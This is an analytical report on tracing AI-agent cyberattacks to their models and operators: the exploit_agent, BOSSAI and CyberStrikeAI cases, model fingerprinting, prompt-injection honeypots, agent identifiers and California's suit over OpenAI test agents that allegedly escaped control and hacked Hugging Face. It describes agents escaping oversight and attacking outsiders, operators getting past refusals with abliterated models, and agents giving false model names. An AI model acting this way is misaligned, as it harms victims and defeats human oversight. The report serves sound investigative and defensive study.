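OpenAI could establish who had attacked Hugging Face because it had kept records of its own test. Attackers who run a model themselves may have similar records, but they do not share them on purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes such a case. Google's analysts came across a server left open to the internet that contained exploit_agent, a harness that connected several agents to both hosted and self-run models.

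*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system studied security updates to popular web applications, looked for the flaws they repaired and attacked those flaws automatically. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google thought a Russian speaker might be involved but named no group or state.

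### Who was in control

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google's Kelli Vanderlee made the narrower claim that the attackers had automated the discovery of the flaw, the writing of the attack code and the break-in. By that description, a person could still have decided what to do with the stolen data.

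A person may also have chosen the French targets, which would put the case in the middle of the scale of autonomy. If the agents attacked any website with a flaw they could exploit, the case belongs nearer the top. Either way, the operator is easier to blame than OpenAI was in July. OpenAI had given its agents a test. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in exploit_agent's settings, by contrast, described the keys to its models as "for auto-exploitation". Somebody who starts a system to break into whatever it can has chosen to commit a crime even if the system picks the victims, though a prosecutor would still have to find that person.

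### What the Russian comments prove

Google based its inference on comments, which are notes in a program's files that people read and the computer ignores. Riley reports that one of them, in Russian, was an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat".

That is an odd comment for a programmer to write. It sounds more like an AI assistant that had produced the file during a conversation and was warning the user not to paste secret keys into the chat. If so, the comment is probably in Russian because the conversation was, which is fair evidence that the user reads Russian. But it would reveal nothing about how the user writes, and anyone who wanted to leave a false trail could have asked the assistant to use Russian. That would have taken one sentence, whereas the Olympic forgery allegedly took months to prepare. The forger wouldn't even need to read Russian, because a model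 can write it fluently, so language mistakes wouldn't give them away.

Even a genuine comment supports only a modest conclusion. The person who builds a harness may not be the one who runs it, and Google suggested only that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both. Otto's headline stated as fact that Russian-speaking hackers ran the attack. Russian speakers also live in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Israel, and most people in Russia do not work for its government.

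Russian intelligence might want access to French media, but so might a criminal who sells stolen data, so the French targets do not show which kind of attacker was responsible. One script on the server removed other attackers' backdoors, which fits a criminal competing for easy victims slightly better than a spy trying to stay unnoticed. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026), warns that state and criminal groups are becoming harder to tell apart, that attackers share tools and that some make false claims of responsibility.

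Other investigators have drawn bolder conclusions from language. In July 2026, a largely autonomous attack compromised 85 accounts in Taiwanese government systems, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Codekeeper reports that the security company Dream found internal communications in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and saw a high probability of a connection to China. Taiwanese officials did not blame China, and OODA Loop notes that Dream did not name a specific group. Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese, and if agents wrote some of the messages, the script could also reflect the model or its instructions. The files contained Traditional Chinese as well, but TechRadar explains that this was in data taken from the targets, so it does not help identify the attacker.

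Language is better evidence when there is a lot of it and the attackers needed it for their work. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who typed 1,801 orders to an agent in nine days and left the record on an open server. Faking that would have meant running the whole operation in a foreign language, which is possible with translation software but tedious. The security company VMRay studied a console that several Russian-speaking attackers used to claim targets and avoid attacking the same ones. They would have had trouble coordinating if they could not read the console's language.

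To take the exploit_agent attribution further, investigators would have to connect the comments to a person. The keys are the most promising lead, because each belongs to an account with a company that hosts a model, and that company may have the prompts, the payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. Those records could still point to a bystander, since attackers also steal keys, as the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's 2026 report did. The company that supplied the server may have records too. Even if the records identified someone, a legal claim against Russia would need separate evidence linking that person to the state.

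### BOSSAI in Taiwan and CyberStrikeAI in Japan

Investigators studied two other agent systems that autumn and made more progress with one than the other. Acronis reported on 4 November that one person based in Taiwan operated BOSSAI, a network of twelve agents. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that some of the agents were idle. The network still targeted hundreds of organisations, including banks and military systems, and broke into universities and emergency services. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker collected data from organisations in three countries.

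BOSSAI's operator first tried commercial models. They helped build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or attack anyone, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their responses included lectures on the law. The operator then locally ran "abliterated" models, which were less capable but whose weights somebody had altered to remove the refusals.

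Acronis found no clear affiliation and presumed that the attacker's motive was money. The attacker had targeted Taiwan's emergency services and military systems and had tried Chinese models, so they could easily have seemed to be working for Beijing. The choice of victims was also a poor guide to what the operator wanted. The operator had told the agents not to ask questions, and the agents skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. An analyst who saw only the attacks might have thought the operator had chosen to spare the base.

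Taiwanese investigators have since identified three suspects in the theft of ambulance data and detained two, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026). The investigators suspect the thieves sold the data to funeral homes. Radar Digital discusses the inquiry together with Acronis's findings, but this does not establish that the lone operator Acronis described is one of the three suspects. If the data was sold, the buyers could be useful witnesses, and running the models privately would not have hidden the operator from them.

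The security company TrendAI learned much more about the tools used against targets in Japan than about the attacker. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that TrendAI examined three exposed server environments and found no evidence that they shared an operator. In one of them, the hacking tool CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents. Within a short period in October, it probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI did not name the operator, and it was unknown which models the attackers had used.

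CyberStrikeAI had written a report on every target in the same format. TrendAI contrasted these reports with the "ad hoc notes" that a human operator would leave. Two unrelated operators who use CyberStrikeAI might therefore leave nearly identical reports. In another of the three environments, where AI had only helped to develop tools and scripts, the researchers could recognise an experienced operator with established ways of working.

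| | exploit_agent | BOSSAI | CyberStrikeAI in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Google | Acronis | TrendAI |
| Main evidence | Exposed server with the harness, its settings and stolen data | The agents' working environment | Exposed server with tools, target lists, logs and reports |
| Models | Hosted and self-run | Hosted for building; altered and self-run for attacking | Unknown |
| Finding about the operator | Possibly a Russian speaker | One person based in Taiwan | None named |
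| Finding about a state | None named | No clear affiliation | None named |

Acronis got furthest in attributing an attack, even though the operator it investigated had to use self-run models. Running the models locally did little to protect the operator, because investigators could examine the operator's whole system.

Identifying a harness narrows the search only slightly if anyone can download it. Markovic reports that both criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have experimented with such tools. A harness that one group built for itself is a better clue because few others are likely to have it, as with the rare code shared by Duqu and Stuxnet. If exploit_agent is private, finding a copy in another operation would connect the two.

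### What open weights remove

Anthropic (2026) disrupted the activity in every case described in its September report and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Nobody can do this when attackers run a model on their own machines, because no provider holds their accounts or logs. The publisher of the weights may have some liability, but it knows no more about the attack than anyone else.

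An attacker who runs an abliterated model on a private machine also avoids refusals. Refusals slowed BOSSAI's operator down, and each refused request to a hosted model gave its provider a chance to notice that an attack was being prepared.

Altering a model also makes it harder to identify. Exact copies of a weights file have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, even though the model may behave exactly as before. Somebody who removes the refusals or trains the model further creates a version that its original developer never released or tested. An investigator who seizes the file can compare its weights with those of known models, but one who has only evidence from the attack must rely on identifying patterns in the model's behaviour, which alterations may obscure.

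Tracing the machine that runs the model can also mislead investigators, because it may belong to another victim. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an experimental program that spread through a network and ran its model on stolen computing power. Real attackers also look for other people's computing power. IT Brief reports that one intruder entered a victim's cloud account and set up AI services there, and another of the operators TrendAI studied was trying to get cheap capacity from other people's AI services.

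Attackers may now lose less by avoiding hosted models. BOSSAI's local models were short of computing power and prone to mistakes, but the security publication Risky Business argues that open-weight models have advanced so far that the novice who breached fourteen companies with Claude and Codex could easily have used one instead. The novice would still have needed hardware to run it. A small model fits on a home computer, but the most capable ones require expensive processors that most people would have to rent. An operator may therefore have to either use a weaker model or leave a payment trail by renting processors.

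The operator of BOSSAI used hosted models for innocent-looking development work and self-run models for the attacks. This split makes an operation hard to detect, because the hosted provider sees only what resembles ordinary programming. But using even one hosted model requires an account, so once investigators find the operation, the provider's records of the development work might identify the person behind the attacks.

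### What remains on the attackers' machines

Agents need written instructions, and a harness often saves these with the agent's plans and results for later use. On one exposed server, the security company CloudSEK found session transcripts, a command history and folders for separate operations. The operator had given the agents their orders over Telegram. Attackers who run everything themselves may keep the prompts and the results of the attack on one server, so an investigator who gains access to it can learn more than the provider or the victim could alone.

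Careful operators can keep fewer records. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who had configured OpenAI's Codex to limit the responses it stored locally. The chat logs were missing, and Unit 42 could not verify how the attacker had used the program. OpenAI may still have had its own records, but if the attacker had limited storage in the same way on a self-run model, investigators would have had no provider to ask for them.

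Google, TrendAI and the researchers who read the French speaker's 1,801 orders all relied on servers that somebody had left open. Attackers who run their own models are therefore probably harder to investigate than these cases suggest. If an operator encrypts the disks and secures the server, investigators are left mainly with what the victims can see and any payments for rented machines. For now, victims can see quite a lot. Markovic quotes Google as saying that these systems "trade stealth for velocity", although Google expects them to become stealthier.

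Evidence on an attacker's server may also be unreliable, because other people can get in. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed how targets of ARTEX, another AI attack tool, could run their own code in the part of the tool that holds credentials. A victim or rival with such access might delete a log or plant a comment in Russian. Investigators can guard against this by comparing the server's files with records held elsewhere, as Hugging Face did when it matched the agents' logs with its own.

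### The model's country and the attacker's

A model's country of origin is weak evidence that the country was involved in an attack. After the July break-in, the American company Hugging Face analysed the intruder's commands with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Attackers also choose models for their ability, their price and how rarely they refuse requests, and none of these depends much on the attacker's nationality.

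Several recent cases cross borders in this way. CloudSEK found that a Russian-speaking seller of access to hacked networks was using Kimi, a Chinese model that had recently been widely publicized. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, mentions an earlier Chinese-speaking attacker who had combined the American Claude Code with the Chinese DeepSeek.

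A model's origin can still shift the probabilities a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators see a 25 percent chance that a Chinese group carried out an attack, and then learn that the attacker used a Chinese open-weight model. If Chinese groups use such models in 80 percent of their attacks and other attackers use them in 50 percent, the discovery multiplies the odds by 80/50, or 1.6, and raises the probability from 25 to about 35 percent. If everyone uses Chinese models equally often, the discovery changes nothing. An attacker who expects investigators to reason this way can also choose a model to mislead them.

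Identifying the model narrows the list of suspects much more when few people could use it. OpenAI had not released the internal model behind most of the July attack, so identifying it would have pointed to OpenAI or to somebody who had got into its systems. Anyone could be running a model whose weights are published. If a model is hosted, the provider's country matters because it helps determine which courts can order the company to hand over its logs. Anyone trying to find out who paid for exploit_agent's keys may need such an order.

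## Fingerprints and identifiers: tracing an agent to its model and its user

TrendAI had the attackers' own logs and reports but did not name the models behind the attacks on Japan. Victims usually have less evidence, because they see only the commands and requests that reach their machines. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried to trace such evidence to a model by looking for its fingerprint, a pattern in its outputs or behaviour that helps to identify it. Other proposals would have agents and the companies that serve them leave records in advance, so that investigators have less to infer.

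### Agent, person or script

Before identifying the model, an investigator has to establish that the attacker was an agent, and timing can help. LimaCharlie, a security company, describes an agent as faster than a person but slower than a script, because it works in quick bursts with irregular pauses and changes course when something fails. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and an operator could obscure the pattern by adding delays.

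Decoys give clearer evidence. Security teams have long run honeypots, fake servers with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to get in is suspect. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, adapted one to catch agents. It used a technique called prompt injection, placing instructions in the server's text that a script would not understand but that an agent might follow and so reveal itself.

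Newer agents mostly recognise injections that ask them to identify their model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted an injection that asked attacking agents which model they ran on. None of the 30 runs produced the right name. In the 21 runs that the researchers could fairly judge, every agent described the text as a prompt injection, and 12 also called the server a trap. One agent recommended flagging the trap in its report to the operator.

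The researchers did much better when they required an agent to name its model to get access. Their decoy appeared to hold keys and passwords for electrical substations, but it would open a session only for a visitor that stated its model, as if this were an ordinary technical setting. A script written beforehand would not have had an answer ready. The agents gave their real model in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the question as hostile during the attack.

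A decoy on the open internet works against agents that look for any weak system. An agent whose operator picks targets by hand will probably never reach a decoy unless a likely victim puts one inside its own network. Decoys also become less effective as attackers learn about them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent identified honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19 percent without the list.

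Some decoys also run code on the machine the attacker is using. This could reveal the harness and its files, but it amounts to hacking back, and the machine may belong to a bystander, as the one used against Hugging Face did.

### What gives a model away

Pasquini and two colleagues published LLMmap in 2025. It sends eight chosen questions to an application and identifies the underlying model from the answers, with more than 95 percent accuracy across 42 model versions. The victim of an attack cannot use this method because the attacking agent will not answer the victim's questions.

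The substation decoy got around this by requiring agents to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change before they could receive the fake keys. The researchers' software broke this text into sequences of two to five characters, gave more weight to the unusual ones and compared the result with a stored profile of each known model. On the two decoys that collected prose, the software identified the right model out of 15 from style alone in 36 to 54 percent of runs, depending on the decoy and on whether it had already processed similar attacks. A random guess would be right about 7 percent of the time.

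The names agents gave were more useful, although many agents gave several. Across three decoys, the 15 models stated a name almost 17,000 times, and nearly half the time it was a different model's name. Thirteen of the 15 gave the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, at least once. The researchers suggest that such names are common in training data, or that developers trained their models on Claude's output. They therefore ignored retired models and obvious placeholders and took the first remaining name, which was right in 84 to 90 percent of runs. Using style when there was no valid name raised accuracy to 90 to 92 percent.

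This is another reason to doubt the line on hackerbot-claw's profile that named Claude Opus 4.5. If the agent wrote the profile itself, the name could be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive.

An investigator who can give an agent tasks has better options, such as testing how it copies text. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings of characters into a tool that rejects any mistake. Models divide text into chunks differently, so they make errors on different strings. An agent's first error identified the right model 67 percent of the time, but it could not distinguish two models that divide text identically. The order in which the agent tried to repair its errors did distinguish them, and including it raised overall accuracy to 96 percent. Accuracy was 65 percent with one string and 93 percent with ten.

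In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used small programming jobs instead. They recorded whether an agent checked its own edits, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when the written requirements contradicted a test. Both methods are meant for customers who suspect that a service is running a cheaper model than it advertises, but they could also help investigators who have seized a working harness identify the model it calls.

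Actions can identify a model even when it writes nothing. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, placed a small tracking program in web pages while agents looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. It recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. The pauses were the strongest clue. The method needs a fairly long visit, as its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.27 after ten actions and 0.72 after a hundred.

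The harness also leaves traces. Another decoy by Pasquini and colleagues included a log file that leaked three passwords and access codes in different formats. Some harnesses hide parts of such secrets before the model reads them, so the form in which an agent later used one helped identify its harness. The decoy also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness timed out. These and similar checks correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 percent of runs. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a related method that identifies web agent products by how they set up encrypted connections, request pages and use the browser.

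| Experiment | What the investigator must control | Models | Result under normal conditions | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | A decoy that the agent attacks | 15 | 90–92% correct | 8% when told to give a false name |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | A website that the agent visits | 14 | Average F1 score of 0.75 | Near chance with a different harness |
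| Zhao and colleagues | The agent's tasks and a view of its tool use | 6 | Not reported separately | 96% correct when told to pose as GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's tasks and its harness | 24 | 91–99% correct | About 80% when some models are not on the list |

### New harnesses, altered models and lies

Attackers choose their own harness, which is a serious problem for fingerprints based on actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their system on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than guessing. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81, but nobody outside the group could have done this for exploit_agent if that harness is private. Fingerprints based on prose are less sensitive to the harness, and the style test by Pasquini and colleagues lost at most four percentage points on one it had not seen. Fingerprints based on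 conversations with the model are more fragile. LLMmap was only 45 to 57 percent accurate when Wang and colleagues ran it inside three coding harnesses.

Most of these tests also assume that the right model is on the list. If it isn't, an investigator may blame a listed model for the attack. Wang and colleagues tested their system on four models that were new to it, and it wrongly matched 12 to 15 percent of the samples to a listed model. LLMmap made this mistake at least 90 percent of the time, although it had not been trained in the same way to detect unfamiliar models.

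An attacker can also alter the model, as somebody had done with the models that BOSSAI's operator ran. These experiments provide little evidence on whether an investigator could still recognise the original. Lugoloobi and colleagues included UI-TARS, which its makers produced by training another model further. It was easy to identify, scoring 0.92 in one of the shopping tests, but the system had already seen examples of UI-TARS itself. The result suggests that further training can give a model its own fingerprint, which would help to link two attacks that used the same altered copy. It does not show that the parent's fingerprint would have been enough to identify it. Distillation (training one model on another's output) may make unrelated models look more alike, and the many agents that called themselves Claude may be a sign of this.

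Lying about the name is easier. Pasquini and colleagues told six models always to give a particular false name, and the agents did so in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 percent, while that of the style test fell only from 81 to 77 percent. The researchers propose trusting a name only if there is a profile of that model, and otherwise judging by style, which would have been right 79 percent of the time. But every false name in the experiment belonged to a model without a profile. An attacker who named a model with a profile, such as a popular one, would get past this defence unless investigators also checked the name against the style.

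Style was much less reliable for identifying the model in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where a conventional style test was right only 30 percent of the time. Their agents had to pose as GPT-4o, and much of their output was strictly formatted input for tools. The decoys prompted agents to write ordinary prose, which leaves a model more room to write in its own way.

A determined attacker could imitate the fingerprint itself. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, showed that a provider could cheaply train a weak model to pass as a stronger one. A small model cannot copy everything a large one does, but it only has to copy the large model's answers to the kinds of question used in the test. Their concern was dishonest providers, but a hacker who knew how a decoy worked could use the same approach to make an attack look like another model's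 work.

### What a match is worth

When a fingerprint test reports a model, the chance that it is right can be well below 90 percent, even if the test detects that model in 90 percent of the attacks that use it. As an invented example, suppose a test detects model A at that rate and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of other attacks. If investigators put the chance that model A was involved at 10 percent before running the test, a positive result raises it to about 67 percent.

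Out of 1,000 such attacks, 100 would use model A, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. About 67 percent of the flagged attacks (90 of 135) would therefore have used model A. The rest would be false matches, which are this frequent because attacks that use other models are nine times as common. If 1 percent of attacks used model A, about 15 percent of matches would be correct.

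A second clue with the same error rates would flag about 81 of the 90 true matches and about two of the 45 false ones, raising the probability that a flagged match is true from 67 to about 97 percent. This works only if the clues are independent, meaning that an error in the first does not make an error in the second more likely. Two style tests on the same text would tend to make the same mistakes. A style match combined with a provider's billing record would be much better, because the two depend on different evidence.

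Deliberate deception can also make separate clues mislead at the same time, as the traces copied from Lazarus did in the Olympic Destroyer malware. An agent that falsely claims to be another model may have instructions to imitate that model's style, so investigators should count the name and the style as one clue unless they can rule out such instructions.

The starting probability matters most for rare models, which would otherwise be the most useful to identify. A victim also needs samples from a model to fingerprint it, and nobody outside OpenAI had any from the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A victim needs no earlier samples to record the name an agent gives for its model. In an early trial on the open internet, a decoy by Pasquini and colleagues recorded an agent that said its model was DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 models they had studied.

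### Identifiers that agents carry

Investigators would rely less on fingerprints if agents carried identification. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose this for agents that deal with hospitals, banks and other critical services. An agent identifier is a lasting digital credential that the agent presents to every service it uses. It contains a unique number and a description of the agent, which can include its developer, its host, the person who authorised it and what it is allowed to do. A registry lets the service check that the credential is genuine and still valid.

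They illustrate this with an invented hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The agent's credential lists the hospital, the model, the permitted task and Angela Smith, the employee it acts for. The agent then starts asking the insurer for a patient's old records, which is outside its task. The insurer blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations and calls the hospital. The hospital finds from its logs that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

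In this example, the identifier ties the action to a responsible organisation almost immediately, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to make that link. It also ties the action to Angela Smith, who did nothing wrong, and gives no information about who wrote the malicious prompt. An identifier shows whose authority an agent was operating under, but investigators still have to find out whether that person ordered the act.

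Attackers who run their own models can leave the identifier out, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most of them to do so. An agent that works through an ordinary browser may look like a person and have no clear way to present a credential. Other attackers might steal or forge an identifier, or change identifiers often. OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found online, and might have used somebody else's identifier in the same way.

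The scheme could still narrow the search. If most legitimate agents carry identifiers, an agent without one becomes suspicious, and services can limit what that agent may do. This requires wide adoption, but several incompatible standards are competing. Current systems are also better at confirming who issued or operates an agent than at confirming its permissions or who is behind the operator.

The more information an identifier carries, the greater the risk to privacy. A permanent number would let different services compare records and follow one person's agents from a bank to a clinic. A list of who delegated what to whom could also expose a company's business relationships. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that keeping such details for investigations may conflict with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they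 need. One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could let an agent prove somebody authorised it without revealing who. Attributing an attack would still require somebody to hold the name and be able to disclose it afterwards.

### Checks on customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out processors or sell access to models. This check would identify the buyer, who may not be the operator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that existing financial rules could extend to verifying the link between an agent and the person responsible for it.

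The reseller that sold the server in the Olympic case knew its customer only as Simon. If it had demanded identity documents, the buyer would have had to forge them, set up a front company or find another seller. A military intelligence agency could do any of these, but a novice would find them harder, and each would create a new trail.

Identity checks do not cover people who run a small model on a home computer. They also fail when attackers use someone else's account, as the French-speaking activist did with stolen API keys. The verified name would then belong to a victim, and might mislead investigators more than an unverified one.

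Identity checks would require every honest customer to hand over documents so that investigators could find a few dishonest ones, and a thief who broke into the company could steal all the documents. Limiting the checks to large purchases would spare most people but miss the small models. Attackers could also avoid the checks by splitting a large purchase among several sellers, unless the sellers compared their records.

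### How long to keep logs

A customer check leads to a name, and a provider's logs can show what the person behind the account asked for. Of these records, prompts come closest to showing that someone gave an order. They are useful only if the provider still has them when somebody asks, and investigations can be slow. OpenAI's staff traced activity related to the July attack back to May, so a company that deleted its records after thirty days would have lost those of the earliest activity.

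Operators can evade these logs by running a model privately or spreading an attack over several providers, and even accurate logs identify an account rather than a person.

Of these measures, longer retention intrudes most on privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. A complete archive would attract hackers, and governments might demand access for purposes unrelated to security. Providers could limit the intrusion by keeping account and connection records longer than prompts, and by preserving full conversations only for accounts identified by a warning or an official request. This would work well against attackers who are noticed quickly but do little against patient ones, whose early prompts would be deleted before anyone had a reason to save them.

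### Reports to the state

Two American states have passed laws requiring developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

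These reports identify a developer and an event. Under the California law, a report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to name the user, which limits the loss of privacy, but an investigator would have to get the name from the developer separately.

The California definition is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which the law sets at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The only other incidents it covers are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.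 An ordinary break-in by an agent would meet none of these conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether the altered transcripts in OpenAI's tests met the last one.

An operator who uses a self-run model does not need to evade the law, because the duty to report falls on the developer. The developer will probably never learn of the attack. Even a developer that runs its own agents cannot report what it has not noticed, so a 72-hour deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover the Hugging Face break-in sooner. Reports could help more if one office received them from both developers and victims and looked for matches.

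### Who gave the order

If Hugging Face had held a perfect fingerprint of OpenAI's internal model and recognised it on the first day, it could have called OpenAI at once. But the fingerprint would have looked the same whether an OpenAI employee had ordered the attack, a thief had stolen the weights, or a hacker had broken in and given the agents a new task, because a model's style and habits come mainly from its training, which ended before anyone gave the agents their instructions.

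An unusual target may hint at the agent's instructions, as the benchmark datasets did at Hugging Face. But establishing those instructions required the prompts and OpenAI's records of who had started the test.

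## California v. OpenAI: the developer in criminal and civil law

OpenAI's records established whose agents had attacked Hugging Face and what task OpenAI's staff had given them, but not what the company owed anyone as a result. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI had already admitted that the agents were its own, so the case depends on when a developer is legally responsible for something that nobody at the company asked its software to do.

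### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, plus a hundred placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of many people at once, such as polluting a river.

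Bonta chiefly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". He alleges that OpenAI removed or left out safeguards that its public models have, assured the public that it ran such tests under constant oversight, and then "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

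The state also alleges that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may not have affected outsiders, since an agent can escape its developer's control without leaving the developer's network. But according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state claims that in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, an outside site for sharing code, and made about 17,000 edits to another outside website, DseWiki.

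The allegation that OpenAI misled the public may be the easiest to prove. California courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive people, so the state doesn't have to find a customer who relied on it. A promise of constant oversight would be misleading if nobody was watching, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not monitoring agents' reasoning as they worked in these tests. The company could reply that it monitored them in other ways, or that its assurances were too general for anyone to take as a promise.

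The nuisance claim is riskier. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law should not be used to regulate how companies make and sell products. OpenAI can also argue that a nuisance usually continues, whereas the four-day attack is over, though Bonta responds that the testing is continuing.

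Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, remove the alleged danger and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack would raise the maximum to $88 million. Counting misleading statements can produce even larger totals. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, calculated largely by counting individual marketing messages. Civil penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would have to sue separately to recover its costs.

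### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards.

Similar incidents at other laboratories are only a partial defence. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the company liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same may be true of AI testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers mainly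 use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain the models with written instructions.

The two sides also dispute access to records. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the rest, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and punish it for refusing. That power may matter as much as the penalties, because only the developer could see the attack in full.

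No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI can first file a demurrer, which argues that the alleged facts, even if all true, would not break the law. On 22 November Bonta was still arguing the case publicly in a newsletter, which The News International quoted in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit has also sued over the attack.

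### Whose intent counts as a crime

California's case is civil. Whether anybody committed a crime depends mainly on a federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress wrote in the 1980s with human hackers in mind. Its broadest offence applies to whoever intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information.

Most of those elements are easy to find in the July attack. Nearly any computer connected to the internet is a "protected computer". Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents obtained private code and data. A person who breaks in with a program has still accessed the computer, so it doesn't matter that no employee typed the commands. The difficult element is intent. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to spare people who entered someone else's system by mistake or through carelessness.

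Three groups at OpenAI could in theory have had the necessary intent. The staff who launched the tests wanted the agents to hack only the targets in the ExploitGym benchmark, which they were entitled to attack. The staff who traced a network scan to the test on 27 June and advised that it could continue knew that agents were misbehaving, but that is well short of wanting them to break into another company. The managers who approved tests with fewer safeguards accepted a risk. On the public evidence, none of them intended an agent to enter Hugging Face's servers.

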